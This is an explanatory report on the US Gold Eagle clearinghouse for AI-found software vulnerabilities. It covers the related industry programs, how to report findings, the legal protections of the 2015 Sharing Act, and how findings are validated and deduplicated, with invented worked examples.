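If Stanley and Corbet are right, duplicate scanning of popular code wastes even more effort than the example above suggests, since a second scan with a similar model finds little new. Fixing a flaw quickly would also matter more than keeping it secret. But a maintainer is more likely to notice a flaw reported five times than one reported once, and nobody in these exchanges gave a measured rate to compare with the 2017 figures.

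### The industry programs

Before Gold Eagle launched, companies had set up several programs to coordinate parts of this work. Two of them, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, affect who scans what because they determine who gets the most capable models.

Glasswing's partners mainly scan their own code, which keeps duplication low without a central schedule. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Introduces Project Glasswing to Identify and Eliminate Security Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, adding industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also scans more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, where duplication is more likely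 because anyone else can scan them too.

Daybreak gives OpenAI's models to security companies and vetted defenders. One part of it, Patch the Planet, comes close to assigning targets. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits send researchers to work with particular open-source projects. More than 30 projects had signed up by June, including Python and the download tool cURL. The maintainers set the priorities, and the researchers remove duplicates before passing findings on. Other companies can still scan the same projects at the same time.

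The other three programs mostly begin after someone has found a flaw. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites with 19 founding members, who share a response team and a single disclosure process. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told ReversingLabs that these members had been scanning the same libraries independently, filing duplicate reports and sometimes shipping conflicting patches. Akrites will also maintain critical packages itself, but only when they have no active maintainer, as Wheeler explained to worried developers.

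Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, runs Athena. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* dates Athena's launch to June 16. Members submit findings through an encrypted portal, and Chainguard merges duplicates and checks whether the latest version of the software already has a fix. According to Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*, submitters receive anonymized, combined information about everyone's submissions. Gold Eagle could use similar information to assign teams to gaps in the search. For example, a coordinator might tell teams that image-reading libraries were producing many serious flaws, without naming a specific library. Athena passes its findings to Akrites so that maintainers hear from one partner, as Chainguard (2026) explained when it added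 members in July.

Lightwell is a commercial service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. When Red Hat announced it in May, the early adopters were mostly large banks and payment companies. Subscribers can get repaired versions of more than 6,500 packages. A more restricted tier lets organizations submit flaws and request fixes confidentially, but Red Hat limited it to financial services at first.

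| Program | Who runs it | What it covers | Stated link to Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Partners' own code; over 1,000 open-source projects | Anthropic agreed to join the clearinghouse |
| Daybreak | OpenAI | Code that users own or defend; selected open-source projects | OpenAI was working with the National Cyber Director's office on carrying out the order |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Fixing and disclosing flaws in critical open-source software | Promised to coordinate with "government efforts" |
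| Athena | Chainguard | Pooled findings and early protection for open-source software | None announced |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Repaired open-source packages for subscribers | None announced |

The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that Anthropic has promised to join, which is the firmest of these links. But the promise doesn't commit the other Glasswing partners, and it leaves open whether Anthropic will share its scanning plans or only its findings. OpenAI and the Linux Foundation made their statements before the July launch, and those statements don't describe any exchange of scan records.

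Many companies belong to several programs. StorageReview reported that IBM and Red Hat joined Glasswing nine days before they introduced Lightwell. JPMorganChase was a launch partner or early member of Glasswing, Akrites, Athena and Lightwell. This overlap should make coordination easier, because a few security chiefs could agree on how to divide the work across most of the programs. It also gives a bank that finds a new flaw several places to report it. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that he hoped the industry efforts would work well with the government's. He expected every flaw to come with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order."

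### Who would follow the plan

Katie Moussouris doubts Gold Eagle can do much about duplicate scanning overall. Deconfliction "only works on the people inside the tent," she told Cybersecurity Dive. Researchers around the world will still scan whatever they like and report directly to maintainers.

She is right that a voluntary plan can't bind outsiders, but it could still save a lot of work. A few well-funded organizations probably do much of the large-scale AI scanning, and most of them already belong to the programs above. If Anthropic, OpenAI and the biggest banks divided up even the few thousand most important packages, they could cover far more code, and a student who scanned one of those packages anyway would do no harm. The plan would help maintainers less, because they will still receive duplicate reports from outsiders. Companies may also have reasons not to join. A shared list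 of scans would show competitors where each company is looking, and a bank may want to scan the libraries it depends on even if someone else already has.

Moussouris's more modest suggestion, to coordinate the government's own scanning, avoids most of these difficulties. The administration can order agencies to list their targets and record their scans without first recruiting volunteers. It's hard to judge how much duplicated work this would prevent, because officials haven't said how much scanning agencies do or how often they scan the same software. The most skilled agencies may also be the least willing to share. If part of an agency looks for flaws to use against foreign targets, it may want to keep its list of scans even from other agencies, because the list would show what it hopes to break into.

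## Submitting a finding

When a company, researcher or AI developer finds a flaw in someone else's software, it is generally best to tell the code's maintainers before Gold Eagle, because the maintainers can usually fix it without the government's help.

### Choosing where to report

The finder normally starts by privately messaging the vendor or maintainer. This is usually the quickest way to get the flaw fixed, and it limits the number of people who could leak it.

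Many vendors publish a disclosure policy that explains where to send a report and what will happen to it. On July 15, the day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom urged all software makers to have one (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). The agencies also suggested that a vendor could use an outside coordinator such as CISA instead of an in-house program (WaterISAC, *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, 2026), so a small vendor's policy may send finders straight to CISA.

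If the vendor doesn't reply, or the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can contact a coordinator, either CISA through VINCE-NT or CERT/CC through the older VINCE. A finder who contacts both should tell each about the other.

Idaho National Laboratory does some of this work for CISA. Bean (2026), who leads the laboratory's disclosure team, explains in *Insights into the CVD Process* that analysts first check whether a flaw already has a CVE number or appears in an old case. Researchers can save them time by searching the CVE list before submitting. If the flaw is new, the analysts open a case and put the researcher in touch with the vendor. The team also collects flaws from public sources and from CISA's own analysis, so CISA may already know about a flaw when the report arrives.

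Gold Eagle is meant for AI findings submitted in bulk. CISA has not said how many findings count as bulk, and a researcher with a single AI-found bug could plausibly use either Gold Eagle or VINCE-NT. VINCE-NT is probably the safer choice for one flaw, because CISA's procedures for individual cases are well established. Gold Eagle makes more sense for an AI developer with, say, 3,000 findings in 400 open-source projects.

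That developer should still contact the maintainers unless Gold Eagle's staff agree to do it. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC didn't have enough analysts for a program of this size. According to the article, reports could wait weeks or months for review without more money. CISA has since taken over its own casework, so the delays may be different. But a maintainer who could fix a serious flaw this week shouldn't have to wait for a federal queue. The developer and the clearinghouse also need to agree on a publication date. K&L Gates expects possible conflicts over timing when a company already runs its own disclosure program.

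*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to keep reporting attacks in progress through existing channels, such as CISA's incident service, the FBI or their own regulator. Some of these reports are compulsory. For example, federal rules give a bank 36 hours to notify its regulator once it determines that a serious incident has occurred, and a voluntary submission to Gold Eagle wouldn't meet that duty. The vendor also needs to know about the flaw the attackers are using, so the victim may have to send two reports on the same day.

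### How to get access to Gold Eagle

Officials have not published a procedure for joining. Soon after the launch, Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on financial law, wrote that it was not yet clear how private companies would take part. K&L Gates had found no guidance on this as of July 29. According to Jamison, CISA's August fact sheet explained what the software does and called it an additional reporting channel, but those details don't explain how a company gets an account or what format to use.

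K&L Gates suggests that companies ask the officials they already deal with at Treasury, CISA or the Department of War. That works for a large bank, which probably speaks to Treasury often, but is much less useful to an independent researcher or a small software company. For them, VINCE-NT is the practical way to submit a finding. CERT/CC's notice about the new platform gives a CISA email address for questions, and an outsider with a large batch of findings could start by writing to it.

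Before sending such a batch, a company should find out in writing who will see the findings, who will contact the maintainers, what happens to reports that CISA doesn't turn into cases, and which legal protections apply. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* mentions contract terms as one way to protect participants if the 2015 Sharing Act doesn't cover them, but the administration has not published any such terms.

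### What a usable report contains

Gold Eagle's submission format isn't public, but CERT/CC's reporting form is a good guide to what a coordinator needs. It has fields for the product, the version and a technical description, preferably with a proof of concept (a file or steps that demonstrate the flaw). Other fields cover the conditions for an attack, what an attacker would gain, and the tools or techniques the finder used. The last part covers contact details and how the finder wants to handle coordination.

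The table below compares a weak report with a good one. The library and its flaw are invented, and the finder is writing to a coordinator because the maintainer hasn't answered.

| Field | Weak report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "Marlow" | Marlow Image Library, open-source edition |
| Version | "Latest" | 4.1.0 and 4.2.1 tested; older versions not tested |
| Description | "Critical memory bug, AI scored it 9.8" | The library trusts the picture size stated in a file and can write past the end of its memory. The report names the function at fault. |
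| Proof of concept | None | A test image that crashes a sample program, with a crash log and steps to repeat the test |
| Conditions for attack | "Remote" | A program must open an image that the attacker supplies. The attacker needs no password. |
| Impact | "Full system compromise" | Crash confirmed. An attacker could probably run commands, but the finder hasn't tested this. |
| Method of discovery | Blank | An AI model, named with its version, flagged the code. A person then reproduced the crash on two computers. |
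| Contact | None | Name and email address; happy to answer the vendor's questions |
| Disclosure preferences | "Publishing Friday" | Wrote to the maintainer on March 2 and March 9 without a reply. Hopes to publish in 90 days, but will wait if a fix is close. |

The weak report gives the version as "latest", which may mean a different version by the time an analyst reads it, and includes no evidence for the severity score. The analyst would have to repeat most of the original research to learn whether the flaw exists. With the good report, the analyst can repeat the test within about an hour and see which claims the finder has confirmed and which are guesses.

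How a flaw was found has become more important with AI. If a widely available model found it from a simple prompt, the coordinator may allow less time before publication, since others could easily find it too.

CERT/CC shares the finder's contact details with vendors and gives credit in anything it publishes, unless the finder asks it not to. Finders can use a pseudonym and, as the form suggests, a free webmail account instead of their usual address. Staying completely anonymous can keep the vendor from asking the finder questions, such as why the test image crashes one computer but not another. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* warns that a reporter without a VINCE account may take no part in the case.

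A bank should leave out anything the vendor doesn't need, such as a diagram of its network or the names of its customers. The form has a box for private comments, which CERT/CC won't pass to vendors or publish. This box is the right place to mention that the bank uses the product in its payment system. The bank should be particularly careful with the product field, because its contents can appear in an acknowledgment email.

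The form works poorly for bulk reports. One submission can describe several flaws only if they all affect the same product, and the description is limited to 20,000 characters. The finder can attach one file of up to 10 megabytes. The developer with findings in 400 projects would have to fill in at least 400 forms, and might have to send some of the test files in separate messages because of the attachment limit. A clearinghouse that accepts the same information as structured data would save work for both sides.

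### What the 2015 Sharing Act protects

Companies have sometimes hesitated to tell the government or each other about security problems for fear of lawsuits. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to reduce that fear. The law lets private organizations voluntarily share threat information with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Lawyers often call the law "CISA 2015," but it is separate from the agency CISA.

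When a company meets the Act's conditions, it gets four main protections:

- Liability: nobody can successfully sue the company for sharing the information. This could matter if a vendor is angry that a bank told the government about a flaw in its product.
- Public-records requests: the government must withhold the information from anyone who asks for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Otherwise, an attacker could try to request a list of unpatched flaws.
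- Antitrust: competitors can exchange the information without breaking competition law. Two banks could compare findings about the same payment software, for instance.
- Privilege: giving the information to the government doesn't cancel its legal confidentiality. A company whose lawyers commissioned a security scan may therefore be able to share the findings and still keep the lawyers' advice out of court.

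The Act also limits the government's use of shared information for regulatory enforcement, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) explains. It overrides conflicting state laws, and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes this as critical to the assurance the Act gives companies.

Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the protections depend on following strict limits in the Act, which Congress included to protect privacy. The company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. What it shares must also be a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure." The Act's definition of an indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so an ordinary finding should qualify, and a patch or workaround should count as a defensive measure. A complaint about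 the vendor's slow management probably wouldn't count as either.

The definitions are older than today's AI models. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thought they could cover much of what AI companies need to share. But he wanted Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This gap matters less for Gold Eagle, because a flaw in an image library is a software vulnerability whether a person or a model finds it.

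Law firms disagree about whether the Act protects an operator from liability for using a defensive measure that someone else shared. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says it does. WilmerHale says the Act protects companies that monitor their systems, but not those that operate defensive measures. The Act's wording supports WilmerHale's reading, because it authorizes companies to use defensive measures on their own systems but its liability section covers only monitoring and sharing. A hospital that installs a workaround from Gold Eagle and accidentally shuts down its scanners therefore shouldn't count on the Act to block a lawsuit.

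The Act doesn't cancel contracts either. If a bank found the flaw while testing software under a nondisclosure agreement, the vendor might still argue that the bank broke the agreement. Getting the vendor's permission first would be much easier than having lawyers work out how the Act's protection from lawsuits applies to such a claim.

### Whether a university-run platform counts as the government

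K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that the Act covers submissions through a university-run platform. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute works for the government but isn't a federal agency. If a court treated the institute as a private organization, a company might still have liability protection, since the Act also covers sharing between private parties. The rules on public records and privilege are a bigger problem, because they apply to information shared with the federal government.

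A company that reports a finding directly to an agency may still not get liability protection. For electronic sharing with the government, a company generally has to use the process that the Department of Homeland Security set up under the Act to be protected. K&L Gates says companies shouldn't assume that submitting to the clearinghouse satisfies this requirement.

The firm wrote this in July. CISA has since moved to VINCE-NT, which removes part of the problem because a company that submits a report there is sharing it with a federal agency. However, officials have not said publicly whether VINCE-NT or the Gold Eagle software is part of the designated process. They also haven't said who operates the computers that receive Gold Eagle's bulk reports, which matters because the institute helped build the intake platform. CISA could answer both questions in a short legal notice on the submission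 page. Until it does, a cautious company should ask for written confirmation or find out whether it can also send the report through the designated process.

### When the Act expires

The Act is in force but expires on December 11, 2026. Congress let it lapse when its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. The bill that ended the government shutdown revived it on November 12 and extended it to January 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* It lapsed again for a few days before a funding law on February 3 extended it through September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing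 law*.

Government funding runs out on the same day, and KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) was still reporting the deadline on December 6. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) describes another stopgap as the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, told reporters that he expected one to last until February or March. Since Congress has repeatedly used funding bills to renew the Act, it will probably do so again. But it would have to include the extension in the bill, because continued funding doesn't automatically renew the Act.

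A longer renewal has support in both parties. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's extension. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to past work on online disinformation by CISA, the agency, and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law.

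The Act's rules continue to apply to information shared under it before it expires, so a report that qualifies on December 10 should keep its protection afterward. A company with a confirmed finding ready to submit therefore has some reason to do so before the Act expires, and it should keep a record of when and how it sent the report. Rushing to submit thousands of unchecked findings would be a mistake, because they would only add to the backlog.

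Reporting a flaw would remain legal during a lapse, but a company that reported one then would lose the Act's protections unless Congress restored them retroactively. Peters introduced a bill during the 2025 lapse that would have done this, but a company can't rely on retroactive protection when it decides whether to report. It could still send the vendor a plain technical description, which rarely needs much legal protection, and hold back more sensitive material until Congress acts.

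The senior White House official at the launch told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. Experience since the first lapse suggests a smaller effect. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in information sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. His members already had years of practice and agreements with one another, but Gold Eagle has to recruit companies that have never sent findings to a federal clearinghouse. Repeated short extensions could therefore hurt it more than they have hurt established groups.

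### Protections outside the Act

K&L Gates advises companies to consider the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program as well. CISA runs it under a 2002 law that does not expire with the 2015 Sharing Act. A company must ask for this protection, and CISA must confirm that the information qualifies. After that, the government can't release the information through a public-records request or use it for regulation, and the law restricts its use in civil lawsuits.

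The program suits findings about a specific facility better than findings about general-purpose software. A water utility could use it to report how a flaw would affect its pumps, because that information concerns the security of critical infrastructure and nobody outside needs to read it. A bug in a general-purpose image library fits less well, because CISA would have to share the details with vendors and eventually publish them, while the program exists to restrict who sees such information. The utility might do best to send an ordinary report about the product and a separate, protected one about its own equipment.

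The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research center, and K&L Gates explains that such centers generally can't compete with private companies. A software vendor therefore has little reason to fear that the institute will use its secrets to build a rival product. But the rules for these centers don't replace the 2015 Sharing Act. They govern the institute's conduct and probably wouldn't stop a court from ordering it to hand over documents. K&L Gates advises companies to learn what the institute's staff can access and to check their own confidentiality agreements before sending anything through its platform.

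Individual researchers risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy that federal prosecutors should decline such charges for good-faith security research. K&L Gates calls this protection fragile, because any administration can change the policy and it doesn't stop a company from suing. State prosecutors can also bring charges under state law.

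How much this matters depends on what the researcher did. Someone who scans open-source code on a personal computer hasn't entered anyone else's system, so the hacking law is unlikely to apply. A researcher who tests a flaw on a hospital's live network faces much greater legal risk, even with good intentions. The vendor's disclosure policy can help. In their July guidance, CISA and its partners asked software makers to include "safe-harbor language" for researchers, which in practice is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith work. The promise covers only the company that makes it, so a vendor's policy wouldn't protect the researcher from the hospital.

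### Regulators and lawsuits

Two days after the launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. This may worry banks more because Treasury leads the program and also includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

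The 2015 Sharing Act reduces the risk of regulatory action but doesn't remove it, because its limits apply only to the information the bank shared. An examiner who finds the same unpatched flaw during a normal inspection can still act on it, and it might be hard to prove that the submission hadn't prompted the inspection.

Lawsuits raise a similar problem. Suppose a bank reports a flaw in March but doesn't fix its own systems, and in June attackers use the flaw to steal customer data. The Act protects the bank from lawsuits for sharing the report, but the customers would sue over the theft and try to show that the bank had known about the flaw for three months. They could ask the bank for its scan results and emails, which don't become secret just because the bank sent a copy to the government.

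Most of that risk exists whether or not the bank submits anything, because the scan itself creates a record. The best protection is to fix the flaw promptly, or to write down why the bank decided to wait and what it did in the meantime. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* advises companies to consider how the program will affect their reporting, documentation and public communications.

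Shane Barney, a former security chief at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given little detail about protections for companies that report voluntarily. He thought this could make them hesitate, especially when a flaw had no fix yet, and he wanted amendments to protect companies that "self-report and try to do the right thing." Broad protection could go too far by covering a bank that reported a flaw and then ignored it for a year. A narrower rule could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the submission itself as evidence but still hold the bank responsible for what it did afterward.

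Gold Eagle is voluntary, but Consumer Finance Monitor expects that bank regulators could come to see participation, or at least attention to the information the program sends out, as part of sound risk management. A bank that ignored a warning from the clearinghouse would then have to explain that decision to its examiners.

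## Checking findings and removing duplicates

The Gold Eagle software is meant to check whether each report is accurate and whether the vulnerability has already been reported. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that VINCE would also support validation, according to The Record, so validation may take place in both systems. Officials have not published either system's methods or error rates. Security teams elsewhere follow a fairly standard sequence of checks, and Gold Eagle probably uses some version of it.

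### Confirming that a flaw is real

In the sample report about the invented Marlow Image Library, the finder says that version 4.2.1 trusts the picture size stated in a file and can write past the end of its memory.

An analyst first downloads that exact version and looks for the function named in the report. Some reports fail at this step because a language model can describe a function that doesn't exist, or code that developers rewrote two releases ago.

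The analyst then builds the library on an isolated machine with no network connection, because a file that demonstrates an attack may also carry it out. A memory-checking tool monitors the program and stops it at the first illegal access. The analyst opens the finder's test image several times, then an ordinary image for comparison. If nothing crashes, the report may still be true. The finder may have used a different compiler or an older type of processor, so it's worth asking them before rejecting it.

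A crash proves there is a fault in the code, but an attacker may have no way to trigger it. Suppose the finder's test program calls Marlow's internal resizing function directly, with a picture width of four billion. Real programs open images through Marlow's public functions. If those functions reject any width above 50,000, nobody can trigger the fault by sending a bad image. The analyst therefore has to repeat the test through the public functions.

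If the fault is reachable, the analyst works out what an attacker would gain. Writing past the end of memory may let an attacker run commands, while reading one byte too far may only crash the program. The project's own rules matter too. For example, Marlow's maintainers may treat the fault as an ordinary bug if they have always said that programs should open only images those programs created.

Some cases will still be uncertain, such as a crash that happens one time in 20, and a person should decide those.

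Vendors do much of this work in CISA's existing program. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) reports that analysts at Idaho National Laboratory ask vendors to validate researchers' claims about previously unknown flaws. The laboratory's Verification & Validation Laboratory assesses the technical impact if necessary. This is sensible for a modest number of reports, because the vendor knows the code best. But with thousands of AI findings, maintainers who are already short of time would have to do most of the checking.

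### What AI can check

AI models can do much of the mechanical work, such as fetching an old version of a library, building it, writing a test program and running it hundreds of times. In May, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers a tool that helps Claude triage its own findings, according to the company's Glasswing update. Memory faults suit automation particularly well because the checking tool either detects an illegal access or doesn't.

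A model can produce a real crash that doesn't show a vulnerability. If it keeps adjusting the test until something breaks, it may call a function in a way that no real program would, or change the library itself. A second checker can catch this by running the test on a clean copy of the library. It should receive the test file without the first model's explanation, which might lead it to the same mistake.

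Flaws in a program's logic are harder to check automatically because they don't always cause a crash. For example, Anthropic's public list of its findings includes a flaw in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's permissions. To confirm a flaw like this, the checker has to know whether the program should have let the person in.

Models also tend to overrate severity. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 open-source findings that its model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. The company's November figures look much better, with Claude and the outside firms giving exactly the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. But this sample includes only findings on Anthropic's disclosure list. The program prioritizes reporting the most serious flaws,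 so the list probably omits many findings that reviewers downgraded. Even in this sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings.

Maintainers are stricter still about which findings they rate as severe. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings of findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says this is because projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it first rates a flaw. Gold Eagle's software would have the same problem unless someone supplied those rules. Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security company Cobalt, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that defenders would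 need to know how the models rank severity.

### Recognizing duplicates

Reviewers often first compare crashes, because software can do this quickly. When a memory-checking tool stops a program, it prints a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running, starting with the one where the program stopped. If two traces share their first few functions, the reports probably describe the same flaw.

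This method can count one flaw as several, or several flaws as one. Marlow's bad write might damage memory that the program doesn't use until later, so one flaw could crash the drawing code in one test and the saving code in another. Unrelated flaws can also crash a program in the same place if they involve the same copying function. The title of one real finding on Anthropic's list, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, gives the crash location as a line in "sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc." That file belongs to the memory-checking tool, not to FreeRDP, so many different FreeRDP bugs could produce the same title.

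Comparing the faulty lines of source code is more reliable. The reviewer has to allow for line numbers that change between versions and for products that contain their own renamed copy of a library.

The best evidence that two reports are duplicates is a shared cause. To check for one, a reviewer can write a small fix for the first report and then run the second report's test file on the repaired library. If the library no longer crashes, the two reports probably share a cause. The fix has to be narrow, because a change that made Marlow refuse every image larger than one megabyte might stop both crashes even if the library had two separate flaws.

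The reviewer also has to check whether the flaw is already known. Bean's team searches CVE records and old cases, but this may not be enough because maintainers sometimes release a fix without an advisory. The reviewer should also read the project's change history.

Delay makes this problem worse. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, also described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

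Duplicates get through even when one organization controls the whole process. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, fell between October and November because the company discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. It doesn't say how many. Gold Eagle has a harder job because it must compare reports from different companies, which may use different tools and describe the same flaw differently.

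### Merging too much or too little

If a reviewer merges reports of two different flaws, the maintainer may fix one flaw and close both reports. The other flaw then remains in the software while people believe it has been fixed. Splitting one flaw into two reports usually does less damage. The maintainer wastes a few hours, and the flaw may receive two CVE numbers, so operators could look for a second patch that doesn't exist.

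A single report can also contain more than one flaw. One of Anthropic's findings in the FreeBSD operating system covers both a use-after-free (a program using memory it has already released) in the terminal code and a separate fault in the code that manages memory. The finding has two CVE numbers, which fits the usual practice of numbering flaws separately if a maintainer could fix one without fixing the other.

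When reviewers are unsure whether two reports describe the same vulnerability, they should keep the reports separate but link them. The maintainer can then read both and decide, and no evidence gets lost. Gold Eagle's software could do this automatically, but CISA hasn't said how the software handles uncertain matches.

### Which findings become cases

A real, new flaw may not need a federal coordinator. When deciding whether to coordinate a case, CERT/CC considers whether the vendor has been silent for about two weeks, whether the flaw affects several vendors, whether it risks widespread damage, and whether the finder wants anonymity. It also considers whether the vendor has fixed a critical flaw without clearly documenting the fix, and whether the finder and vendor could benefit from a mediator.

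CERT/CC doesn't use the six conditions as a scoring system or say how many a case must meet. It promises to respond to vendors and finders within three days, but a response doesn't mean it has accepted the case.

The condition about silence could become a problem with AI findings. A volunteer with 200 reports waiting will often take more than two weeks to answer, so ordinary bugs they would eventually have fixed could start to qualify for coordination. The number of such cases would grow with the number of reports.

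CISA may use different conditions for Gold Eagle reports, but officials have not published them.

### A worked example with 1,000 reports

Suppose Gold Eagle receives 1,000 reports. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Of these, 300 are false. The other 700 describe 350 real flaws, each reported twice, and 50 of those flaws are already known. If an analyst spends two hours on every report, the batch takes 2,000 hours.

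Now suppose an automated check runs first and keeps 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. Software then merges duplicates and removes reports of known flaws, without mistakes.

| Stage | Real items | False items | Total | Analyst hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| After the automated check | 630 | 15 | 645 | 1,290 |
| After merging duplicates | About 347 | 15 | About 362 | About 723 |
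| After removing known flaws | 297 | 15 | 312 | 624 |

The check wrongly rejects 70 true reports, but it loses very few flaws because each one has two reports. If the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting both reports of a flaw is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The check would therefore lose 3 or 4 of the 350 real flaws, including about 3 of the 300 new ones. The analysts save 1,376 hours, nearly half of them from merging duplicates and removing known flaws.

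The errors may not be independent, however. If two similar AI models found the same flaw, both reports may include the same kind of weak test file, and the check may reject both for the same reason. In the worst case, whenever the check rejects one report, it also rejects the other. Gold Eagle would then lose 35 real flaws, 30 of them new. The system would look more efficient because analysts would spend only 570 hours reviewing 285 items, but it would have lost ten times as many flaws as it would with independent errors.

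Merging errors could matter more than validation errors. If the software wrongly merged 5% of the 297 new flaws into other reports, about 15 would be lost, five times as many as the automated check lost in the independent case.

Analysts could measure the check's mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the 355 rejected reports. About a fifth of those are true, so a sample of 50 would contain roughly 10 true reports and take 100 hours to review. Analysts could then see whether the reports matching those 10 had survived. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend learning how many real flaws the system discards, and it would give Gold Eagle an error rate to publish.

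### What published programs have found

Anthropic's scans of open-source software give some idea of how often AI findings turn out to be real. The company defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that its Claude models produce, before any triage. By November 2, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they had reviewed.

The 94.2% rate is high, but some of those findings may have given maintainers nothing new to fix, because Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The reviewed findings also weren't a random sample, since the program gives priority to the more serious ones. About five in six candidates had received no outside review, and the rate among those could be higher or lower.

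The table compares the May and November totals. The May figures come from Anthropic's Glasswing update and a mailing-list post, archived by Openwall (2026), that copied the dashboard's text at the time.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
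| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of findings that had been patched doubled in just over five months, although part of the increase may come from the duplicates that Anthropic removed in November. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by then, so they had at least seen most of the unpatched findings.

Garrity doubts the confirmation rate, which was 91.4% when he examined the data about five months into the project. Anthropic's disclosure list then included 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new one. His stronger objection is that the dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, more than twice as many as the list.

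Garrity also retells what happened to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the download tool cURL. Anthropic's model produced five findings in cURL, of which one was a confirmed vulnerability, three were false, and one was a bug with no security impact. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, and real flaws may be unusually hard to find in cURL because it is well tested. Still, the case suggests that people who know the code may be harder to convince than an outside reviewer.

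Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic does publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The hash lets outsiders check later that nobody has changed the details, but it doesn't show whether the finding is correct. Outsiders can judge that only once Anthropic publishes the finding, after the disclosure period ends.

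Companies that scan their own code seem to have an easier time checking findings. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic reported both results but didn't give Cloudflare's false-positive rate. Reviewers inside a company know what the software is supposed to do and can ask the person who wrote it, which Gold Eagle's analysts usually can't do.

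### Whether false reports are still the main problem

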